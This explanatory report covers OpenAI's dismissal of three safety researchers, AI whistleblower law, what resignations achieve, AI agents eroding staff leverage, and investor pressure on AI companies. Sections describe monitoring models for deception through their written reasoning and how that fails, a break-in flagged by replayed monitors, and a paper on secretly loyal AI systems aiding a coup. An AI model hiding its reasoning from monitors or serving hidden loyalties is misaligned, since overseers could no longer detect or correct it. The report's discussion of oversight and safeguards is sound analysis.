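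The company has not published details of any violation. Most public information about the individual grounds comes from the researchers, who described them in social media posts and an open letter of 8 October.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation |
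| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from materials, and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

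Korbak added that OpenAI gave him this reason only orally and gave no details of what he had said or when. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) quotes Korbak's account of a security guard taking his badge and walking him out.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of the article about Astra. They said the article had harmed their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared memo meant for the board, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

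Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a written rule while following what they understood as normal practice, especially during an investigation with few precedents. OpenAI may also have found real violations and punished them more harshly because of who had committed them. To test that, an outsider would need to see the policies as they stood in August, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things. OpenAI's endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier* is some evidence that it tolerates concern about safety, although endorsing a statement that its own chief scientist had signed was easier than tolerating close, private contact with outside critics.

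OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both cases the company alleged a breach of confidentiality and the employee said it was ordinary consultation, so colleagues could learn what they were allowed to share only by seeing who was dismissed.

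### Three recommendations and the response

The researchers made three recommendations in their letter to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, and to two other safety bodies at OpenAI.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. Altman had said on 12 September that independent evaluators would get ongoing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit METR's work.

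They also wanted OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models. Safety staff often look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and this stops working if the model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. The researchers argued that companies should not pursue developments that weakened such monitoring further as long as they relied on it.

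The remaining recommendation was to support open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and outside experts, with clear rules on what staff may share. This seems the easiest to carry out. Written rules would help employees who want to comply, and would also make it easier for OpenAI to justify dismissing anyone who knowingly broke them.

According to NPR, OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Even with that agreement, managers still decide how much access an auditor gets and which conversations break the rules.

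Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

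### What does California's SB 53 protect?

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model.

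A safety researcher would normally qualify. A product engineer who came across the same evidence might not, and the final text leaves out contractors.

The law protects a covered employee who tells one of the following about a danger:

- California's Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a manager with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem

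To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve particular kinds of harm, including help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, or a model that evades its developer's control. An employee who is mistaken is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

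Suppose a covered employee warns the Attorney General about a model in March, and the company dismisses them in April for mishandling a document. In court, the employee would have to show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate, independent reason. It could point to others it had dismissed for the same offence. A judge can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

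Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This could get information to a board without management deciding whether to pass it on. But a quarterly summary may come too late if management plans to release a model in three weeks.

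An older provision of the California Labor Code protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a suitable person inside the company. SB 53 mainly adds protection for covered AI staff who report a catastrophic danger that may not be illegal.

### Federal and European protection

Federal protection for employees of AI companies comes mostly from general laws. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue over retaliation, and can receive 10–30% of the money collected if penalties exceed $1 million. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, including to their managers. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026, while OpenAI was still private. If Anthropic misled investors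 about its safety testing, an employee punished for reporting it might have a federal claim even if the danger fell below California's threshold.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets someone report a suspected violation of law by giving trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. An engineer making such a report can therefore show a regulator how a model works without being liable for stealing the design.

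These laws cover violations, so they often don't help an employee who has found a danger that breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover more reports of such dangers. In September 2026 a general federal AI safety law had supporters in both parties but was still a proposal, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

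The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former workers as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they have already reported a violation to the authorities, who haven't acted adequately in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive may help staff in AI companies' European offices, but a researcher employed in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

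### What can a company still punish?

A California company can generally dismiss an employee who gives confidential information to a journalist or an outside safety group. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protected such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. According to Nolan, Bullock considered it a separate question whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three researchers, and he would not judge that without more facts.

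Protecting every outside disclosure would be risky, because an employee could send a dangerous model's design to a group with poor security, and the company couldn't get it back. But METR was examining the break-in at OpenAI's invitation. A narrower law could protect staff who answer an appointed auditor's questions in good faith and keep the material within the audit. Without such protection, auditors may depend on employees who risk their jobs by helping them.

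The researchers might have a legal argument if OpenAI dismissed them partly for raising concerns internally. Balesni said he had discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives. Under SB 53, he would still have to show that he was a covered employee, that he reported a kind of danger the law covers, and that his report contributed to his dismissal. His contact with outside groups would not meet that test by itself.

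Companies may also dismiss employees who refuse assigned work or break genuine security rules, even if they have previously raised concerns. California law limits employers' ability to punish political activity, which gives some protection to OpenAI staff who donated to political opponents of the company's president. Employees who publicly criticize their company's products have less protection, unless the criticism also concerns working conditions or another protected subject.

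### Who was the Anthropic whistleblower?

CBS News published a video about testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower" alongside its article *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The whistleblower was probably Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he planned to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of the companies.

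If the video was about Coxon, he was a whistleblower only in a broad sense. He resigned and gave a public warning, and The Straits Times mentions no retaliation by Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, so SB 53 might not have covered him even if he had taken his concerns to the Attorney General while still employed.

### What protection can achieve

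Protecting employees from dismissal is not enough if the people who can fix a problem do not act on their warnings. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin attributes this account to the House Democrats' letter, which cited The New York Times.

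Their warning also seems to have identified a weakness that OpenAI could fix. In October the company replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. If the employees' concerns had reached the Safety and Security Committee in time, it could have asked for better monitoring before the tests continued. SB 53's reports to directors may make this more likely, but the directors can still side with management.

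Legal protection is also slow. An employee may win a case long after the disputed model has reached the public, and other companies may be reluctant to hire a known whistleblower in the meantime. The Straits Times describes a New York City proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for reported violations. That could partly make up for a lost career, but someone who exposed a serious danger would receive nothing if the company had broken no rule.

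Regulators can do more with a report when they have the legal power to act on the problem it describes. By October, California's Attorney General had subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, so an employee with relevant evidence could take it to an official investigation. His office can also enforce the safety commitments OpenAI made in 2025. For a large developer without a similar agreement, SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Some researchers would lose more than that in unvested equity if they were fired for speaking to the wrong person.

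## Does resigning change what a company does?

Resigning rarely reverses the decision that prompted it. When an employee threatens to resign, managers have a reason to concede, because they can still keep the employee. After the employee leaves, managers gain much less from conceding, unless they expect others to follow. OpenAI's staff won Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to resign.

A completed resignation can still affect a company, though not always in the direction the employee wanted.

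### Four effects of leaving

| Effect | How it could change the company | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Work slows because nobody left can do it | Projects slip after the departure while similar teams keep pace |
| Public signal | Colleagues, customers or officials learn of a problem and press for a remedy | The company soon changes the thing the employee complained about, and people involved cite the resignation |
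| Weaker safety faction | Fewer people inside object to the next decision | Objections become rarer or fail more often, and the leavers' staff and computing power go to other work |
| New or stronger competitor | The leavers build AI elsewhere and their old employer reacts | Insiders or documents link a change of plan to the rival |

Lost skill and publicity can help a cautious employee's cause. A weaker safety faction hurts it, and a competitor could do either.

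People also leave for ordinary reasons, so a cluster of resignations means little without knowing the usual rate of departures. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years. That is about 18% leaving each year, so a team of 30 would lose five or six people a year even without any dispute.

### The departures that founded Anthropic

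Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, as Hetzner notes, and several colleagues joined them in founding Anthropic. The group included leading researchers behind GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year. Their departure was a good test of whether losing skilled people can stop a frontier developer, and OpenAI still finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, less than two years later. The departures may have delayed GPT-4, but no public evidence shows this.

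Anthropic, the competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, probably had more effect on OpenAI than their resignations did. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders heard rumours in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and told staff to launch one within weeks. That chatbot was ChatGPT. If the account is right, Anthropic's founders, who had reportedly left partly because OpenAI was releasing products too fast, helped to speed up ChatGPT's release. The account relies on unnamed insiders, and OpenAI might have hurried anyway because Google was also working on chatbots.

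Anthropic may have pushed OpenAI towards caution as well. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Between the two, the British government asked companies for such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Anthropic also gave unhappy OpenAI researchers somewhere to do similar work, which makes any later threat to leave more believable.

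The effect on OpenAI's internal politics is much harder to judge. If Dario Amodei had stayed, the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 might have had a senior ally whom the researchers respected. But he might equally have lost the argument long before then.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how humans could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

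Within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. The resignations probably contributed, since a team that has lost both its leaders is easy to break up. But Leike's complaint suggests that the team was already struggling to get resources before he left.

The publicity may have done more good. On 28 May, two weeks after the resignations, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee, with a remit close to what Leike had said was missing. The board had several reasons to act, because OpenAI was also dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements and starting to train a new model. Altman sat on the committee at first, and it became a more credible check only when OpenAI made it independent that September. If the resignations did contribute to its creation, this is probably the most useful thing anyone has achieved by leaving OpenAI.

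The safety faction shrank faster than ordinary turnover would explain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He was a critic of the company and his numbers were estimates, but a loss of about 14 is well above the five or six expected in a whole year at the baseline rate.

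Some of the expertise OpenAI lost went to a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, and John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work, followed in August. Someone who cares about the safety of the whole industry might accept these moves because the research continued, but they left OpenAI with fewer people to question its releases.

Rosie Campbell left OpenAI because of a decision it had already made. She worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, including the danger that a few companies might control a disproportionate share of it. According to The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony in May 2026, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve the team. Its members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none where she could do the work she wanted. The account also says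 that OpenAI's Superalignment team ended in late 2024, but the company had disbanded it several months earlier.

Campbell's departure therefore didn't cause the closure, and OpenAI is not known to have reversed it. She told the jury it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done". She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. A resignation from a board can weaken a safety faction more than a resignation from a research team, because a departing director takes away a vote.

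Her testimony shows that publicity can come long after a resignation. About 17 months after leaving, she described under oath, in a court full of reporters, how the company had changed. But her evidence didn't lead to any order against OpenAI, because Musk had sued too late.

### A resignation over the Pentagon contract

Caitlin Kalinowski had led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI since November 2024, according to Oreskovic (2026). On 7 March 2026 she announced that she had resigned over the company's agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She accepted that AI has a role in national security. According to TechRadar's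 *OpenAI's head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal*, she objected that OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined", which she called "a governance concern first and foremost".

OpenAI kept the contract. It tightened the wording on surveillance, but her resignation couldn't have caused that, because Altman announced the change in the first days of March, before she resigned. She may have contributed to it by objecting internally, as other employees did.

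The company also disputed how important she was. In a statement in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), OpenAI said she was neither a researcher nor the head of all robotics, and named the people who ran the robotics and consumer hardware divisions. OpenAI had an obvious reason to play down her role. But if the statement is accurate, the people directing both divisions remained after she left, and the company lost relatively little expertise.

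Reuters and AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) brought the executive's resignation international attention, but OpenAI had already faced a week of criticism over the deal. A resignation is likely to change more when the employee reveals something new or is the first to object.

Resigning may also influence a government more easily than an employer. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic caught the attention of members of Congress, but neither he nor Alex Turner of Google DeepMind is known to have changed company policy by leaving.

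### What rivals will pay for one researcher

Some researchers could do their employer far more damage by leaving than others could. The best public evidence is how much rivals have offered them, because a company would not normally offer more than it expected a person to be worth.

Meta made the largest offers in 2025, while assembling a new AI laboratory. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted after Meta doubled the offer. Bloomberg put the package for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's foundation models team, at more than $200 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, a description Meta disputed. Tulloch refused at first, then joined Meta that October.

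Altman's claim that Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses is less reliable. He had reason to make a rival look desperate, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that such sums were for a few senior roles and were not simple signing bonuses.

Meta's package for Deitke, a young researcher, came to about $62 million a year. That was roughly 40 times OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025, which The Wall Street Journal put at about $1.5 million per employee, already unusually high for a start-up.

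A gap this large is possible because a small improvement in a very large training run is worth so much. If a run costs $1 billion, a specialist who can make it 10% more efficient saves the company $100 million, and perhaps only a few dozen people have run anything of that size. They also know which ideas have already failed, which a rival would otherwise have to pay to find out. If an ordinary engineer leaves, the company loses some months of work while it recruits another.

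Senior researchers can take colleagues with them too. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, co-founders of Thinking Machines, and other staff soon followed. In the threshold model of petitions, people like these reduce the number of signatures everyone else needs to see before signing.

The pay that shows employees have this leverage can also make them less willing to use it. Someone who would forfeit $150 million of unvested equity needs a strong conviction to leave, or a rival willing to replace the equity. Most of the famous moves of 2025 and 2026 were between employers who wanted the same work done, so they put no pressure on anyone over safety. They may even have made principled resignations easier to ignore, since a company that loses people every month has learned to operate without them.

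SignalFire's other retention figures suggest that people stay for more than money. SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta. The figures predate Meta's largest offers, so they don't show whether those offers worked.

OpenAI responded to the competition by changing its equity terms. It cut the time new employees had to wait before any of their equity vested from 12 months to six in April 2025, and abolished the wait that December, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Verge reported that it also gave special bonuses to about 1,000 research and engineering staff in August. Ending the wait slightly strengthens new employees' position in a dispute, because someone who resigns or loses their job after four months now leaves with some vested equity.

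### Could AI agents do the work of the people who leave?

The force of a threat to resign depends on how much losing staff would hurt the company. The same is true of many petitions, since managers have to consider what the signatories might do next. If AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can take over the work, losing staff hurts the company less and employees lose leverage.

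OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%.

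Agents are starting to cost nearly as much as people. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The figure was just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to an earlier report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September. That report also describes office hours that some teams held to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This may matter for employees' leverage, because colleagues would have missed that team's help much more a year earlier.

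These figures cover tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean that agents could replace 46% of OpenAI's researchers. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so people may simply have become better at picking suitable ones. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. Agents' ability also varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. On these numbers, people who monitor training runs would lose leverage well before people who write inference code.

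### Why leverage might rise before it falls

Automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes the related argument that faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit if the other parts of research are a strict bottleneck.

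When AI agents speed up research, each researcher supports more output, so the company loses more when one of them resigns. Let h be the share of research time spent on work that only people can do, and suppose agents do everything else k times faster. Output per person then rises by a factor of 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k). If people are needed for half the work and agents are eight times faster at the rest, output per person rises to about 1.8 times its previous level. In that case it can never more than double, however fast the agents become.

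If h falls to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times, and a single resignation could hold up a very large amount of work. The company stops needing anyone only when h gets close to zero. Employees' leverage could therefore grow for years and then disappear quite suddenly, so past experience would be a poor guide to how much they will have.

Resigning gives employees leverage only if their work is hard to reassign. Engineers whose coding is automated could learn to set goals and check results, and if many of them can do it well, the company doesn't depend on any one person. The effect of resignations also depends on whether agents can continue without people. Suppose agents do half the work at a company and 900 of its 1,000 researchers resign. If the agents' half continues without people, the company keeps 55% of its output. If every project needs a researcher's judgement, it keeps about 10%, the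 same as it would have kept without any agents.

At OpenAI, people still provide much of that judgement. The September report states that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. But The Rundown AI's summary of the November interviews suggests this may be changing. Interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

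Even if human judgement stays essential, very few people may have leverage. Management could choose whom to keep and pay them so much that they would lose a lot of money by resigning. A petition from hundreds of engineers would then be less threatening, although it could still persuade or embarrass management. Greg Brockman held back $25 million after staff complained, without any reported threat to resign, and AI agents would not have changed that.

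### Staff as witnesses and as a check

Employees also know things that the public and the board do not. If an AI agent takes over a researcher's work, the researcher still remembers a suppressed test result and still has the right to report it to California's Attorney General. Outsiders are likely to take a warning more seriously if it comes from someone who has built these systems.

Some employees hold another kind of credential, the permissions that let them change code or release a model. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer did little of the work but could still block the deployment. Managers can take this power away by giving the permission to someone else or to another agent. Employees may keep the power that comes from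 knowledge for longer, but if agents do most of the research, fewer people will see the evidence.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes this reasoning much further, examining how a small group, possibly the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to take control of a country. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader would no longer need people's cooperation.

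The main risks the paper describes are AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. An AI company's staff are an early safeguard against all of these. At present, a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need researchers to train it, and any of them could object or tell someone. If AI agents did the training, there might be almost no witnesses. The paper therefore recommends rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of powerful capabilities among people who can check one another.

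AI companies are probably not near this point. An agent that fails more than half of its afternoon-length tasks cannot run a company by itself, let alone a government, and a chief executive would still depend on outside suppliers of chips, electricity and money. But even partial automation would matter, because a leader who needs 50 willing people has an easier task than one who needs 5,000, especially if the leader can choose the 50.

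### How to tell whether employees are losing leverage

A company could directly test how much leverage resignations give employees by recording how long each project takes to recover when part of its team resigns, compared with similar projects that lost nobody. If the typical recovery fell from six months to two weeks, employees would have lost much of their leverage, regardless of benchmark results. Planned absences could provide similar evidence before any dispute. No frontier developer is known to publish such figures.

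METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much human time a fixed piece of work needs. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with the help of one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the same speed-up held across a company's work, the company could get the same results with a little over half the staff time. A pilot on one well-defined task can't establish that, but repeating the test every few months on several kinds of research would show where people are becoming easier to replace.

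Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI. The Rundown AI reports that, by the company's index, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude also supplied some of the ratings. Employees' leverage depends as much on the supervision as on the percentage, because the index could reach 90% while every project still depended on the same three people. Companies would therefore also need to publish how often staff intervene and how many must agree before a large training run or a release can go ahead.

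Pay is one way to check employees' leverage without relying on the companies' own reports. If rivals kept bidding hundreds of millions of dollars for a few researchers but stopped competing for ordinary engineers, leverage would be concentrating among fewer employees. If bids fell for everyone while the companies kept growing, that leverage would probably be disappearing. A fall in investment could also push pay down, so any comparison would have to account for how much money the industry was raising.

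Outsiders will struggle to check most of the other measures. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, probably mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. For now, employees are among the few people who can see how much leverage they have left.

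## Do major backers push AI companies towards caution or speed?

Major backers of frontier AI developers have mostly pushed for growth. Investors set deadlines for OpenAI to restructure, and Google tied part of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. No investor is publicly known to have used its funding to make a frontier developer adopt a safeguard that managers had refused. AI agents may come to do much of these companies' research, but the companies will still need money and chips from their backers.

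Amazon came closest to pushing an AI company towards caution in June 2026, when its chief executive told US officials about a weakness in a new Anthropic model. A day later the government imposed controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline. If Amazon wanted that result, it got it by talking to the government rather than by using its rights as an investor.

### Influence without a majority of the votes

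A backer can keep some control over its money by paying in stages. Suppose an investor promises $10 billion, pays $2 billion at once and holds back the rest until the company reaches a sales target. If the company delays a model and misses the target, it doesn't receive the remaining $8 billion, which it has probably planned to spend. An investor that pays the whole $10 billion at the start can only complain, sue or sell its stake afterwards.

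A funding round can also depend on a single event, such as a change in the company's legal form. Consent rights let a minority investor block particular decisions, as Microsoft could once block a merger at OpenAI. A board seat gives an investor a vote. A board observer can't vote but attends meetings, and so may hear about a decision while there is still time to argue about it.

Some backers have leverage beyond their money. A cloud company that owns the chips a developer uses affects how much the developer can train and when, and may take years to replace. A licence to the developer's technology lets a backer keep using it if the relationship fails, which was part of Microsoft's strength in November 2023.

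### The deadlines behind OpenAI's restructuring

Two funding rounds gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to change its structure.

| | October 2024 round | SoftBank's agreement, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $6.6 billion | Up to $40 billion, including $10 billion from co-investors |
| Condition | Specific restructuring changes | A recapitalisation of the for-profit company |
| Deadline | Two years | End of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances |
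| Penalty | Investors could ask for their money back or for better terms | The second payment would fall from $30 billion to $10 billion |
| Result | OpenAI restructured about a year early | Investors paid in full, $41 billion in the end |

In OpenAI's 2024 round, investors bought convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares if the company meets agreed conditions. Heise's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* put the eventual shares at just over 4% of the company. News reports differed on what would happen if OpenAI missed the conditions. The Wall Street Journal reported that investors could withdraw, according to Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached*, while The Peak cited documents seen by The New York Times under which the money would become debt. The two accounts are compatible, since a note that never converts is still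 a loan.

Investors could also have pressed for more shares. At the agreed valuation of $157 billion, $6.6 billion bought about 4.2% of OpenAI. If they had renegotiated the valuation down to $100 billion, the same money would have bought 6.6%, leaving a smaller share for everyone else.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a larger penalty. Under SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), missing the deadline would have cost OpenAI $20 billion, half the total investment. In October 2025, Reuters (2025) cited a report by The Information that SoftBank's board had approved the last $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI completed the restructuring. OpenAI did so on 28 October. SoftBank paid on 26 December, raising its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

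OpenAI's leaders agreed to the terms, including the deadlines, and had their own reasons to want a structure that made it easier to raise money. But the terms made it very expensive for them to change their minds or let a dispute over the nonprofit's rights drag on. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* pointed out that OpenAI's promise to its 2024 investors created a problem, because someone would have to compensate the nonprofit for what it gave up.

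SoftBank's condition, according to its announcement, was that OpenAI recapitalise its "economic waterfall", the rules for dividing profits among investors and the nonprofit. The condition did not require the nonprofit to give up control, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California wanted, and still get the money. The deadline may even have helped the attorneys general, since each month of negotiation brought OpenAI closer to losing $20 billion.

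In return, investors got shares without the old cap on profits, in a company that could more easily go public. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until artificial general intelligence is verified, whichever comes first, and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider. None of the reported funding conditions concerned safety.

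### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

After the November 2026 listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, not counting some extra shares sold by the banks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two stakes at more than $300 billion. Both companies hold non-voting Class N stock, which generally converts to ordinary, voting Class A stock if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

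Contracts also limit the size of the stakes. Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that Google's stake cannot exceed 15%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports a 12% cap for Amazon. Amazon's 14.6% stake would exceed that cap unless the cap excludes some of its holdings.

Both companies are also suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon invested $5 billion at the same time and offered up to $20 billion more, on top of the $8 billion it had already put in. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, Anthropic will have agreed to spend about three dollars with Amazon for every dollar it receives.

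Google and Amazon attach different conditions to the money they have yet to provide to Anthropic. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports, so a safety delay that reduced Anthropic's sales could also reduce its funding. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's credit facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. A slow release would not stop Anthropic from borrowing, but late deliveries could leave it short of both chips and credit.

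At its listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N stock privately to seven companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found that five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google bought about $10 billion of the stock. This counted towards money it had already agreed to provide if Anthropic met certain conditions, and reduced the amount remaining from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic got the cash without having to meet those conditions, so Google now has less money to withhold.

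Suppliers have other contractual rights, including over what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure the company. The debts themselves may matter more. Broadcom has offered notes of up to $42 billion to help Anthropic pay for chips, with 9% interest added to the debt. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

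Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. Fixed costs and uncertain revenue give managers a reason to release models quickly, even if no supplier asks them to.

### Investors in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

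During its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the US Department of Defense threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk". The contract at stake was worth about $200 million, or 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The label was a much greater danger to Anthropic than losing the contract, because it could make Pentagon contractors stop using the company's models.

The largest backers said little in public. On 4 March a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon that it was "concerned" about reports of such a designation. The letter did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026).

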